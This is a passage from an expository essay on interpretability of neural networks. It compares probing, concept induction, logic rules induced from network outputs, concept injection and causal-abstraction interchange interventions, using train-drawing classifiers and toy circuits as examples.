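The model depends on something that the probe reads, since removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. Removing just 16 features, chosen by both their match with the probe and how active they were, flipped almost as many, 17.6%. The probe's weights alone were a poor guide to which features matter. The 12% figure does not show how much of what the probe reads the model uses, because the second ranking measures sensitivity to tiny changes rather than use. Removing 16 features chosen by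 that ranking alone flipped only 5.4% of answers. The difference between shared and probe-only features also shrank, to 12.2% against 8.5%, when the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. All of these results come from one layer of one model.

In the same study, Tiwari and colleagues trained an alternative probe with penalties of different strengths on large weights. Its accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%, but its 30 most important features changed almost completely between the weakest and strongest penalties. The small sets of predictive units that Input Reduce finds on the trains may not be unique either. For example, another pair of activations might predict EmptyTrain just as well as the pair it found in network A.

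### From a unit to a logical label

Concept induction works in the opposite direction. A probe starts with a concept and looks for it in the activations, while concept induction starts with a unit and looks for a logical description of the images that activate it. Pascal Hitzler's group at Kansas State University has developed the approach for neural networks. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, applied it to a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. For each of the 64 units in one of its last layers, they proceeded as follows:

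1. Run 1,370 photographs through the network and note the unit's highest activation.
2. Collect the photographs that produce at least 80% of that value as positive examples P, and those that produce at most 20% as negative examples N.
3. Link the objects in each photograph, which people had already annotated, to an ontology K, a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia.
4. Search for a class expression E such that K entails E(p) for every p in P and does not entail E(q) for any q in N. If no expression achieves this, take the one that gets the largest share of the examples right.

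Unit 1 received the label "cross_walk". A high score in step 4 is weak evidence by itself, because a very narrow label can score well just by excluding many negative examples. Unit 60 received the label "paper towels and jar" with a score of 0.999, but none of the 87 new pictures retrieved for that label activated the unit.

The group therefore checked every label on new images from a web search. Of 186 pictures found with the keyword "cross_walk", 88.7% activated unit 1, compared with 28.9% of pictures found with other labels. Dalal and colleagues counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its pictures activated the unit. Of the 50 units that responded to any photograph, 20 had confirmed labels. They then used more pictures to test whether each unit's activations were higher for its own label than for the others, and 19 of the 20 labels passed.

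This is a proper test of a prediction, since most labels failed to reach the 80% threshold, but it doesn't show what else activates the unit. The label "central_reservation", for the strip between the lanes of a road, passed because 97.5% of its pictures activated the unit, but so did 85.4% of the other pictures. Dalal and colleagues address this by reporting error rates for stronger activations and for groups of units. Four units together responded to 81% of pictures of skyscrapers and 13% of the rest.

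Different labels for the same unit can also pass the test. The researchers obtained alternative labels from GPT-4 and from CLIP-Dissect, a method based on a model that matches images with words. Concept induction labelled unit 3 "night_table", CLIP-Dissect labelled it "dresser" and GPT-4 labelled it "Bedroom". All three labels passed both tests, which is unsurprising, since bedrooms tend to contain night tables and dressers. For a justification, however, it matters whether the network detected a piece of furniture or a type of room.

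Even a unique and accurate label would describe only when a unit is active, not what its activation does to the output. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, November 2026) illustrates this difference in networks that classify crops, weeds, plant diseases and flowers. Earlier work had shown that many such networks can often give the right answer from a patch of 20 × 20 pixels that contains little or nothing of the plant. The new study described the units' responses to these patches in terms of measurable properties such as edges and texture. On held-out test images, 13,164 of 48,013 pairs of a unit and a kind of property (27.4%) met the criteria for a real association. At the study's 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about 2,400.

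The share of associations that held up did not rise with the networks' accuracy on background patches. For pictures of sugarcane, accuracy on the patches was 7.8 percentage points above chance, and 40.5% of the associations held up. For cassava, accuracy was 13.6 points above chance, but only 19.2% held up. The study concludes that its associations "do not establish which features causally influence classification decisions" and proposes changing the features to test their influence.

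### Can a failed probe rule a justification out?

A defender of probing could accept all this and still argue that failed probes can rule out explanations, even if successful ones prove little. For example, if suitable probes cannot find freight wagons anywhere in network B, then an account in which it reasons from freight wagons to type B would seem to be wrong. Probes also need little labelled data, and even ICON's results became stable with about 250 labelled images.

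The argument depends on the word "suitable". Suppose two units are each either on or off, all four combinations are equally common, and a concept is present exactly when one unit is on and the other is off. The two activations determine the concept completely, but no linear probe can be right more than 75% of the time. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that a linear probe may fail because the network lacks the concept or because it encodes the concept non-linearly. Barez and colleagues consider it inappropriate to conclude from a probe's low accuracy that the concept is absent.

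A more powerful probe makes failure more informative but less likely. Anything visible in a drawing can in principle be worked out from the pixels, and the early layers of a network usually preserve most of what the pixels contain. A sufficiently powerful probe with enough labelled examples would therefore detect freight wagons from those layers whether or not network B used that information.

The choice of layer also affects which concepts can be extracted, because a network can use a concept in an early layer and keep only the result. Network B, for example, may have used long wagons early on to work out whether the train was long, which could be why "has a long wagon" was hard to extract from its last part.

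A probe's failure to find a concept is more convincing when there is evidence that the probe could have found it. In the skin-cancer networks, the same method found the microscope frame in the early layers, and in the late layers of networks that relied on it, but found almost none of it in the late layers of the network trained without it. It would be hard to maintain that this network diagnoses melanoma from the frame. For the trains, one could train a network specifically to recognise freight wagons, confirm that the probe finds the concept in it, and then apply the same kind of probe to each layer of network B.

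Even so, checking whether concepts can be read from the activations would mainly help against explanations that come from elsewhere, such as a user's guess about what the network is doing. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's method builds justifications only from concepts that its mapping networks can detect, so its justifications have already passed this check. The four-wagon train i2 has two justifications, one from passengers and one from freight, and mapping networks can read the concepts in both from network B. Probing therefore cannot determine which justification, if either, describes how network B reached its output.

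## Evidence from agreement between a logical theory and the outputs

A justification covers only one drawing, so a logical theory that predicts a network's output for thousands of drawings seems a stronger candidate for an account of how the network classifies them. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite wrote the theory behind their justifications themselves, as the ontology. In *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) instead used a program to learn a theory from each network's behaviour, without an ontology, and then measured how often the theory and the network agreed.

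### Fitting a theory to a network

Inductive logic starts from examples and looks for axioms that would explain them. Concept induction does this to find labels for single units. Fulde (2023), in a review also called *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, describes the same kind of search for a whole network. The positive examples are the images for which the network outputs yes, and the negative examples are those for which it outputs no. The program looks for a set of axioms H that, together with facts about the concepts in each image, entails TypeB(x) for every positive example x and for no negative one.

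Suppose network B outputs yes for a long freight train and for a passenger train, and no for a train that is only long and for one that is only a freight train. The definition TypeB ≡ (LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain) ⊔ PassengerTrain fits all four examples. The examples are labeled with the network's outputs rather than the correct answers, so if network B outputs yes for a train that is not of type B, a theory H that matches every output has to reproduce the mistake.

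If no H short enough to read fits every example, the program returns an approximation. The natural way to score it is by fidelity, the share of test images on which H and the network agree.

### Where the conditions in a rule come from

Every rule needs a vocabulary, and the choice of vocabulary decides how closely the rule can be tied to the network.

The oldest methods use the network's inputs. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, trace rule extraction to the early 1990s, when researchers worked with small tables of measurements. A typical result was a single tree of conditions on the input columns, which they judge was often an unfaithful approximation of the network. A simple model trained to imitate a complex one is called a surrogate, or proxy. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*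 (2025) repeats Rudin's well-known 2019 objection that explanations added to a black-box model afterwards cannot be fully faithful to its computation. Taken literally, the objection is hard to dispute, since a surrogate performs its own computation. A surrogate can still reach 100% fidelity, because fidelity measures only how often its outputs match the network's.

For images, conditions on single pixels would be unreadable, so other methods use concept labels that people have attached to the data. In a talk, Hitzler (2017) proposed linking a network's inputs and outputs to an ontology and running DL-Learner, a program that learns description-logic definitions from examples. The resulting rules are in human terms, but as De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021) pointed out, such a method encodes only the network's input-output behaviour, not its internal workings.

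Ferreira and colleagues also used DL-Learner, but took the concept facts from mapping networks, which probe the original network. If a probe detects a freight train that isn't in the drawing, that error is included in the facts. The theory therefore relates the original network's output to what a probe can find inside that network, rather than to what is in the drawing.

NeuroLogic, a method from Geng and colleagues, goes further by building its rules from statements about individual units. It selects units that are active for nearly all inputs of a class, finds the units in the previous layer that contribute most to them, and learns a threshold for each of these contributing units. A condition in a rule might then be "unit 12 is above 0.7". For image classifiers, the method searches for regions of the picture whose removal makes the condition false, and a person names those regions. One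 rule for a ResNet connects the class "dog" with nose, legs and ears. The conditions do describe the network, but their names depend on how a person interprets some image patches, and the program still learns from data how to combine the conditions.

### Theories for the three train networks

Ferreira and colleagues again used one network for each type of train. They trained mapping networks for eleven concepts on 800 images, kept those that were at least 90% accurate, induced a theory from 3,000 images and tested it on another 1,000. They repeated this 20 times. The most frequent theories were

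TypeA ≡ WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain

TypeB ≡ (FreightTrain ⊓ LongTrain) ⊔ (PassengerTrain ⊓ ¬EmptyTrain)

TypeC ≡ MixedTrain ⊔ RuralTrain

DL-Learner's definitions of types A and C are the same as those in the ontology, which it was not given. Its definition of type B has an extra condition, ¬EmptyTrain, which should exclude nothing, since a train with a passenger car is not empty. The condition can only make a difference where a mapping network has misclassified a drawing, so it may well be a correction for such errors.

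The researchers then varied the concepts available to DL-Learner. Leite and colleagues give the average fidelity to each network:

| Available concepts | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven, about trains and wagons | 99.72% | 98.71% | 99.33% |
| Six, about whole trains | 99.76% | 98.82% | 99.46% |
| Ten, about wagons only | 94.55% | 97.50% | 98.16% |
| Five that are insufficient | 50.16% | 92.53% | 76.78% |

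With six concepts about whole trains, the theories were logically equivalent to the ontology's definitions. With concepts about wagons, fidelity was only a little lower, except that the result for network A varied widely from run to run (a standard deviation of ten percentage points). Here is the theory for type A at that level:

TypeA ≡ (∃has.PassengerCar ⊔ ¬∃has.FreightWagon) ⊓ (∃has.ReinforcedCar ⊔ ¬∃has.PassengerCar)

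In other words, a train with a passenger car must also have a reinforced car, and a train without a passenger car can't have a freight wagon either, so all its wagons are empty. These are the same war trains and empty trains, described by their parts. Two theories this different can both be true of one network, just as "the kettle is boiling" and a description of its water molecules can both be true.

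The wagon-level theories for types B and C are less harmless:

TypeB ≡ ∃has.(LongWagon ⊓ PassengerCar) ⊔ (≥ 3 has.Wagon ⊓ ≥ 2 has.FreightWagon)

TypeC ≡ ∃has.EmptyWagon ⊓ (¬∃has.LongWagon ⊔ (≥ 3 has.Wagon ⊓ ∃has.PassengerCar))

In the ontology, two passenger cars of any length are enough for type B. The learned theory lacks this condition, so it excludes a train of two short passenger cars. For type C, the ontology's mixed trains need a freight wagon, a passenger car and an empty wagon. The learned theory replaces the freight wagon with "at least three wagons", presumably because a train with one wagon of each kind has three. A long passenger car followed by two empty wagons is therefore type C under the learned theory but not under the ontology. Average fidelity at this level was nonetheless 97.50% and 98.16%. Network C may count wagons, as a reader of its learned theory could reasonably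 conclude, or it may detect freight. The fidelity score on these images would be nearly the same either way.

### What high and low scores can show

High fidelity was to be expected here, as correct justifications were, because a correct theory and an accurate network are both right about nearly every image and therefore agree. The informative images are the few that the network gets wrong. If the theory, given readings from the activations, made the same mistakes, that would suggest that it follows the network and not just the task. An overall fidelity percentage does not show how often the two agree on these images.

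To check whether DL-Learner can fit a theory to anything, Ferreira and colleagues drew 20 random sets of five concepts from the ontology, many of them insufficient to define the types. Average fidelity fell to 72.6%. In the example in the last row of the table, the best theory DL-Learner found for network A was TypeA ≡ ⊤, which classifies every train as type A. This theory was right half the time because half of the images were of type A.

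This does show that high scores are not automatic, but it does not separate the network from the task. The researchers also scored each theory without the network, by applying it to the true concept labels and comparing the result with the true type. That score fell just as far, to 71.9%. The missing concepts were ones that anybody would need to define the types, whatever the network was doing. The same experiment also produced a warning about the upper end of the scale. For network B, the five concepts led to this theory:

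TypeB ≡ (≥ 3 has.Wagon) ⊔ LongFreightTrain

It makes every train with three wagons a type B train, even if all three are empty. Its fidelity was 92.53%.

In another experiment, Ferreira and colleagues trained the mapping networks on between 50 and 1,200 images and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. As expected, since the theory takes the mapping networks' outputs as its premises, more accurate mapping networks gave theories with higher fidelity (r = 0.82). A fidelity of 80% could therefore mean either that the main network does not follow any short rule over these concepts or that the mapping networks are poor. Fulde expects poor mapping networks to be common outside the laboratory. He argues that the features in the train drawings are almost discrete and easy to separate, which allows accuracies that are unrealistic for photographs. He also warns that larger mapping networks might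 compensate for a poor choice of activations but lead to false assumptions about what the main network computes.

### Fifty networks and four traffic signals

Each type of train had one correct definition, so a theory of the task and a theory of the network would look alike. The most interesting experiment in the study avoids this problem by using a task that the networks could solve in more than one way.

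The researchers added four traffic signals to each drawing, at the top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right. A signal is on if it contains a symbol, and an image counts as On if any of its signals is on. They arranged the data so that every image with a top signal on also has at least one bottom signal on, and vice versa. A network can therefore solve the task completely by looking only at the top signals or only at the bottom ones. The researchers trained 50 networks to at least 90% accuracy.

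They first induced a theory for each network from the dataset's labels for the four signals. The result was the same all 50 times:

On ≡ BottomLeftOn ⊔ BottomRightOn

The equivalent theory about the top signals would have had the same fidelity, because both theories give the same answer on every image in the data. Fulde attributes the constant result to DL-Learner, which is deterministic and so breaks the tie the same way each time. The theory refers to the bottom signals rather than the top ones because of the search program, so reading that choice as a description of any of the 50 networks would be a mistake, however well the theory predicts their outputs.

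When the researchers used mapping networks instead of labels, the theories differed:

| Signals in the induced theory | Share of networks | Number of networks |
|---|---|---|
| The two top signals | 22% | 11 |
| The two bottom signals | 42% | 21 |
| Other combinations | 36% | 18 |

The images and the search program were the same as before, so the variety must have come from the activations or the probes that read them. A real difference between networks could produce it. If a network uses only the bottom signals, and its later layers retain no trace of the top ones, a probe for the top left signal can rely only on whether the image is On. If half of the images are On, and "left only", "right only" and "both" are equally common among them, the probe's accuracy can be at most five in six, or 83%. That is below the 90% threshold, so the concept would be dropped, and DL-Learner would have to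 build its theory from the bottom signals.

This is evidence of partial faithfulness. The theories learned from activations varied with the inner workings of networks that give the same outputs, which theories learned from labels cannot do. The 11 theories about the top signals are stronger evidence than the 21 about the bottom signals, because DL-Learner returns the bottom signals by default. It would also have returned them for a network that encoded all four signals perfectly, since the readings would then have equalled the labels. Some of the 21 theories may therefore come from networks that relied on the bottom signals, and others from networks that encoded all four.

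Agreement between a theory and a network's outputs does not show what the network relied on. The experiment established that the two top signals appeared in 22% of the theories, whereas Fulde writes that 22% of the networks learned to classify by considering just those signals. Small random errors in the mapping networks could also break a tie, and training new mapping networks several times for the same main network would show how often this happens. A network might also encode the top signals clearly in its activations while its output depends on the bottom ones. Nobody had an independent record of which signals each network used, so the theories could not be checked against one.

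The researchers describe their result in different ways. In the 2022 abstract, they mention evidence that the theories are "faithful to the representations learned by the neural networks". The presentation by Leite and colleagues describes the theories as faithful to the network's classifications, which is a claim about fidelity only. In *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network* (2025), de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite still called the theories faithful to the internal classification process, but added that the method "mostly captures correlations between the concepts of interest and the model's output" and is therefore unsuitable for working out what the network would do if a concept were different. They saw no guarantee of faithfulness for rules over labels supplied by people. The caution about correlations seems right, because every step of the method, from training the probes to scoring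 the theory, relies on observing the network on ordinary images without changing anything.

### Inputs on which rival theories differ

A small invented example shows how much depends on the choice of test images. A network has to recognise a certain type of train. Let F be 1 if the train carries freight and 0 if not, and let L be 1 if the train is long and 0 if not. The network computes the score

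s = 0.2F + 0.8L

and outputs yes if s is above 0.5. In the 1,000 training images, all freight trains are long and all long trains carry freight. Two people propose rules for the network. One is "yes if the train carries freight", and the other is "yes if the train is long".

| Images | Number | Score | Network | Freight rule | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight and long | 500 | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes |
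| Neither | 500 | 0.0 | no | no | no |
| Freight only (new) | 100 | 0.2 | no | yes | no |
| Long only (new) | 100 | 0.8 | yes | no | yes |

On the training images, both rules have a fidelity of 100%. On the 200 new images, the freight rule has a fidelity of 0% and the length rule 100%. No number of additional images of the original kind would have distinguished the two rules. If 20 of the 1,000 images in an ordinary test set had been of the new kind, the freight rule would have scored 98%, and most people would have taken it for a good explanation with a little noise.

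Researchers can test rival theories by writing them down first and then choosing inputs on which they disagree. Bench-Capon did something close to this in 1993 when he tested his hospital-benefit networks on applicants who were certain to meet every condition but one. For the signals, the dataset contains only 10 of the 16 possible combinations, because the three with only top signals on and the three with only bottom signals on never occur. A rule can give either answer on each of those six, so 2⁶ = 64 different rules over the four signals fit the data perfectly. Drawings with only the top signals on would separate the networks that respond to them from those that do not. For network C, someone could draw a few hundred trains with a long passenger car and two empty wagons to test whether three wagons can take the place of freight.

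Such tests can only distinguish between theories that someone has thought of. Some combinations, such as an empty train with a passenger car, are impossible to draw. A network's response to a kind of image that never occurred in training may also be a poor guide to how it handles familiar ones. For instance, a network that combined evidence from top and bottom signals could answer erratically when the two conflict.

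Even complete agreement with the outputs does not show that a logical theory captures the whole computation. In the invented example, the length rule matches the network on all four kinds of image, but the network also gives some weight to freight. Suppose a dark background lowers the score by 0.4. A long train with freight then scores 0.6 and still gets a yes, while a long train without freight scores 0.4 and gets a no. The length rule accurately summarized the outputs for the cases tested, but it omitted the effect of freight on the score, which was present in those cases too.

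A correct definition of a class also does not show that a network recognises the class through its parts. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) used images in 18 classes, each defined exactly by a conjunction of a layout, a shape and a type of line, such as a ring of ovals with fuzzy edges. The study did not establish a causal connection between the networks' representations of the parts and their representations of the whole. To find one, researchers have to change the representation of a part and observe the effect on the output. Inductive logic could then work from the results of these experiments instead of from passive observations. *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) takes this approach, inducing theories from causal analyses of circuits, the groups of components inside a network that together produce a particular behaviour.

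## Evidence from changing a concept inside the network

Suppose network B outputs yes for a drawing because the network has detected a long freight train. If researchers change that concept inside the network to a short train and let the rest of the computation run, the output should change to no, unless something else makes the train type B. A justification that describes the mechanism implies this prediction, so researchers can test the justification this way.

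*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a network that adds three numbers, x + y + z. The hypothesis is that the network adds x and y, stores the sum in a particular group of units, and then adds z. To test this, one runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), then copies that group's activations from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the output changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the group carries the sum but does not affect the output, the output stays at 6. A probe would find the sum in those units whether or not they affect the output.

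### Concept injection

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite developed a test of this kind for human-defined concepts. They call it concept injection. Amnesic probing can only take a concept away, whereas injection can also add one, and it leaves the network's weights alone. For a concept C, such as "has a passenger car", it works as follows:

1. Collect 200 images that show C and 200 that do not.
2. For each unit, estimate how its activations are distributed over the first set (f₁) and over the second (f₀), and compute its sensitivity r = 1 − ∫ min(f₁(a), f₀(a)) da. If the two distributions do not overlap, r is 1. If they coincide, r is 0.
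3. Keep the units whose r exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, start high and lower it step by step, testing each set of units on a fifth of the images. Stop when 15 further units have brought no improvement.
4. For each unit kept, a "concept unit", compute its median activation over the images with C and its median over the images without C.
5. Run the network on a new image with the concept units fixed at the first set of medians, to inject C, or at the second set, to inject ¬C. The later layers compute the output from these values.

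By the sensitivity measure above, using medians produced the expected output in 98.0% of cases, compared with 89.7% for an earlier technique that alters activations until a probe's reading changes. *On Modifying a Neural Network's Perception* (de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, 2023), an earlier version of the study, suggests that this is because many units carry the same information and a probe learns to rely on a few of them, so the probe technique leaves most of the others unchanged. The small sets that Input Reduce finds may therefore be enough to read a concept but not to change it.

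Reading and changing can differ even with two units. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, use a model in which an activation pattern is the sum of a concept part and an unrelated part. Suppose that

unit 1 = α + β,  unit 2 = β,

where α is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and β is unrelated variation. The ideal probe computes unit 1 minus unit 2, which equals α, so it gives both units equally large weights. But to switch the concept on and leave everything else alone, one has to raise unit 1 by 1 and not touch unit 2. Raising unit 1 and lowering unit 2, as the probe's weights suggest, would also shift β. Concept injection reduces this problem by examining units one at a time, since unit 2 on its own does not distinguish images with the concept from images without it.

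The train experiments used network A, which has about two million units. Between 10 and 40 of them qualified for each of four relevant concepts. Individually, the 20 units most sensitive to a relevant concept could predict it with an average accuracy of 97% to 99%. For concepts irrelevant to type A, average accuracy was 60% for long wagons, 61% for open-roofed wagons and 67% for long freight trains. It was 84% for mixed trains, perhaps because they contain passenger cars, which are relevant.

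### Trains, traffic signs and a dog's face

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used the ontology to work out what each injection should do. A train with a passenger car but no reinforced car is not a war train. If its wagons are not all empty, it is not of type A either, and network A should output no. Injecting "has a reinforced car" should then turn the output to yes. For each concept, the researchers formed four sets of test images, according to whether they would add or remove the concept and whether this should change the output. They did the same for a network that sorts German traffic signs into four classes with 99% accuracy. There, adding a black symbol to a "road closed" sign should make the network output "other prohibitory sign". These are the shares of images with the expected output:

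| Concept | Concept units | Added, no change expected | Added, change expected | Removed, no change expected | Removed, change expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty train | 14 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Has a passenger car | 21 | 98.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% | 91.0% |
| Has a reinforced car | 18 | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 92.0% |
| War train | 11 | 100.0% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Black symbol (signs) | 148 | 97.5% | 91.4% | 99.3% | 96.0% |
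| Black band (signs) | 43 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 99.9% | 94.7% |

The columns where no change was expected are as important as the others, because their scores would be low if injection merely disrupted the network or pushed it towards yes whatever the image showed. Together, the results are much better evidence that network A uses these concepts than any probe could provide.

The researchers also examined type A trains that network A had wrongly rejected. Where a mapping network had missed a reinforced car, injecting that concept corrected the output in 96.1% of cases, compared with 98.7% for missed passenger cars. Because network A had initially misclassified these trains, the result cannot come simply from the network and the ontology both being right.

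The test on photographs is harder to interpret. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite took MobileNetV2, a classifier trained on the large image collection ImageNet, and one of its classes, a dog breed called the Rhodesian ridgeback. They defined the concept "Rhodesian ridgeback face" by 98 photographs and found 109 concept units for it. They then covered the dogs' faces in the validation images and injected the concept:

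| | Original images | Faces covered | Faces covered, concept injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right breed ranked first | 70% | 36% | 64% |
| Right breed in the top five | 100% | 64% | 88% |

Covering the faces shows that this part of the picture affects the network's answer. The recovery after injection shows that the 109 units can raise the score for the breed, but some of them may respond to the breed as a whole rather than to its face. Changing such units would restore the right answer even if the network had never used faces. Injecting the face of a different breed would be a useful comparison. The sample is also small. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the recovery from 36% to 64% amounts to 14 photographs.

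### An inference that works in only one direction

Injection can also reveal how a network relates two concepts, neither of which is its output. In the ontology, an empty train has no passenger car, which one can state in two logically equivalent ways:

EmptyTrain ⊑ ¬∃has.PassengerCar

∃has.PassengerCar ⊑ ¬EmptyTrain

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite injected "empty train" into network A on 1,000 drawings of trains with passenger cars. In 95.6% of them, the output of the mapping network for "has a passenger car" switched from present to absent. When they injected "has a passenger car" on 1,000 drawings of empty trains, the output of the mapping network for "empty train" switched to absent in only 2%.

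Now take a train t2 that has a passenger car and is not a war train. Network A outputs no, and a justification for this output could consist of these lines:

- t2 has a passenger car;
- t2 is not a war train;
- a train with a passenger car is not empty;
- the type A trains are exactly the war trains and the empty trains.

The argument is valid, its premises are true, and the network's output is correct. But as an account of the mechanism, it says that the network rules out an empty train because there is a passenger car. When the researchers supplied the information that there was a passenger car, the network almost never ruled out an empty train. An implication and its contrapositive are logically equivalent, but a causal process can run in one direction without running in the other.

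De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite conclude that the network has learned the first relation and not the second. This conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The network may compute whether a train is empty directly from the shapes of the cargo, without using the 21 units for passenger cars. Changing those units would then have no effect on the reading of emptiness, even though the network always distinguishes the two kinds of train in ordinary drawings. The 95.6% could also be partly an artefact. A mapping network for passenger cars may take some of the "empty train" units as inputs, in which case injection changes the mapping network's output directly, without any inference by the original network. Retraining the mapping network without those units would settle this. The criticism of the justification holds either way, because the justification requires the passenger-car units to influence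 the reading of emptiness, and the experiment found almost no such influence.

### A threshold tuned on the expected answer

Step 3 of the method is circular. To choose the threshold, the researchers compared the output after each injection with the output that the ontology predicts, and kept the set of units that gave the best match. This biases the procedure toward units that make the network appear to follow the ontology, whereas a test of a justification should be able to show that the network does not follow it.

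The circularity is mild here because the researchers tuned a single number on 80 images, ranked the units without using any output, and computed the final scores on other images. The result also doesn't depend on finding one exact set of units, since the best-performing sets for "empty train" ranged from 13 to 26 units.

Comparing the two versions of the study nevertheless suggests that the choice of units matters. In the 2023 version, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used more images and stopped searching for units much sooner than in the later one, after more than three further units without improvement. When they removed "has a passenger car" for type A trains whose output should have stayed at yes, it did so in only 74.5% of cases. They suspected that network A had learned a spurious correlation. In the later version, the nearest equivalent test gave 99.0%. They defined the two sets of images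 differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Either the first selection of units made the network appear flawed, the second hid a real flaw, or the difference lies in the images.

A better procedure would be to set the threshold using only the sensitivities, before looking at any outputs, and then report results for a range of thresholds.

### What it takes for a simple model to be true of a network

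The theory of causal abstraction defines precisely when an account that uses a few concepts is true of a network with millions of units. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from other variables. A neural network is such a model, with its units as variables. So is a symbolic account, with variables such as "long train" that are either true or false. Intervening on a variable means fixing its value and ignoring its function, while the variables that depend on it are still computed by their own functions.

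Let L be the network and H the simple model. An alignment assigns each variable X in H its own set of units, Π_X, and a map π_X that translates the activations of those units into a value of X. Units that belong to no set are ignored. Together, the maps give a translation τ from states of the network to states of the simple model. They also give a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the simple model. H is a constructive abstraction of L if

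τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that has a translation, where Run(Lᵢ) is the state that the network reaches under intervention i. In words, one can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the simple model, and the two always agree.

The usual way to test this is the interchange intervention, the kind of swap in the example of x + y + z. One chooses a base input b, a source input s and a variable X. One runs the network on s, records the activations of the units in Π_X, and runs it on b with those units fixed at the recorded values. One then does the same in the simple model, giving X the value that it has for s. Over n such swaps,

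interchange intervention accuracy = (number of swaps after which L and H give the same output) / n.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats interchange intervention accuracy as one graded measure of faithfulness. It points out that this measure reduces to fidelity, the ordinary agreement between outputs, when the base and the source are always the same input, because the intervention then changes nothing.

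### A circuit small enough to check by hand

Geiger and colleagues give an example that one can work through completely. The input consists of four numbers, each 0 or 1, and the task is to say whether the two pairs show the same relation. For (1, 0, 1, 0) the answer is yes, because both pairs are unequal. For (1, 0, 1, 1) it is no. The simple model has two intermediate variables:

B₁ = 1 if x₁ = x₂, otherwise 0;  B₂ = 1 if x₃ = x₄, otherwise 0;

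and it outputs yes if B₁ = B₂.

The network does the same job with weighted sums and the function ReLU(n) = max(0, n). Its first layer has four units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄),  h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

Its second layer has another four:

g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄),  g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂),  g₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂),  g₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄).

The output unit computes

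y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄),

and the network's answer is yes if y is 0 and no if y is positive. There are only four cases:

| First pair | Second pair | g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄ | Sum before the last ReLU | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| unequal | equal | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 − 0.99 | 0.01 | no |
| equal | unequal | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 − 0.99 | 0.01 | no |
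| unequal | unequal | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes |

The two minus signs in the output unit are essential. If +0.99 replaced −0.99, the input (1, 0, 1, 0) would give y = 1.98 and the wrong answer.

The alignment assigns h₁ and h₂ to B₁, assigns h₃ and h₄ to B₂, and ignores the second layer. A pair of activations translates as 1 if the two are equal and as 0 if they differ. Suppose the base is (1, 0, 1, 1), the source is (0, 0, 1, 0), and B₁ is swapped. In the simple model, B₁ changes from 0 to 1 while B₂ stays at 1, so the output should change from no to yes. In the network, the first layer is (1, 0, 0, 0) for the base. The first two values in the source's first layer are both 0, and copying them into the base's first layer gives (0, 0, 0, 0). Then y is 0, and the answer is yes, as predicted.

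When h₁ and h₂ come from s and h₃ and h₄ come from b, the first layer is in exactly the state that the input (s₁, s₂, b₃, b₄) would produce. The network gives the correct output for every input, so its output after the swap matches the simple model's. This holds for every such swap, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100% and the other swaps don't need to be tested.

Geiger and colleagues contrast this circuit with another, which has a variable D₁ that records whether the first pair is equal. Nothing reads D₁. A second variable works out the answer directly from all four inputs and passes it to the output. The simple model agrees with this circuit on every input, and a probe would decode B₁ from D₁ perfectly. But swapping D₁ never changes the output, while swapping B₁ in the simple model changes it whenever the base and the source differ in their first pair. If all inputs are equally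 likely, that happens half the time, so the accuracy is 50%. Fidelity and probing give both circuits full marks, and only the swap separates them. (Under more permissive ways of dividing a system into variables, the second circuit also counts as an implementation of the simple model, and so do a great many others.)

Variables rarely match units so neatly in trained networks. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers who trained a network on a version of this task found no groups of units that matched B₁ and B₂. They did find a match after rotating a layer's activations, so that each variable corresponded to certain directions rather than certain units. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation by adjusting it until swaps produce the outputs that the simple model predicts. This is circular in the same way as the injection threshold, with far more numbers to tune,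 so it is essential to test on new swaps and preferably on new kinds of input.

Interchange interventions do not find structure in every network. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied them to two networks that classified the logical relation between two sentences full of words like "every" and "no". One, based on the language model BERT, was right in 88.5% of test cases, and its internal workings partly matched a tree-shaped logical model of the task. The other was right in 46.3% and showed no such structure.

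### Testing the justification for a type B train

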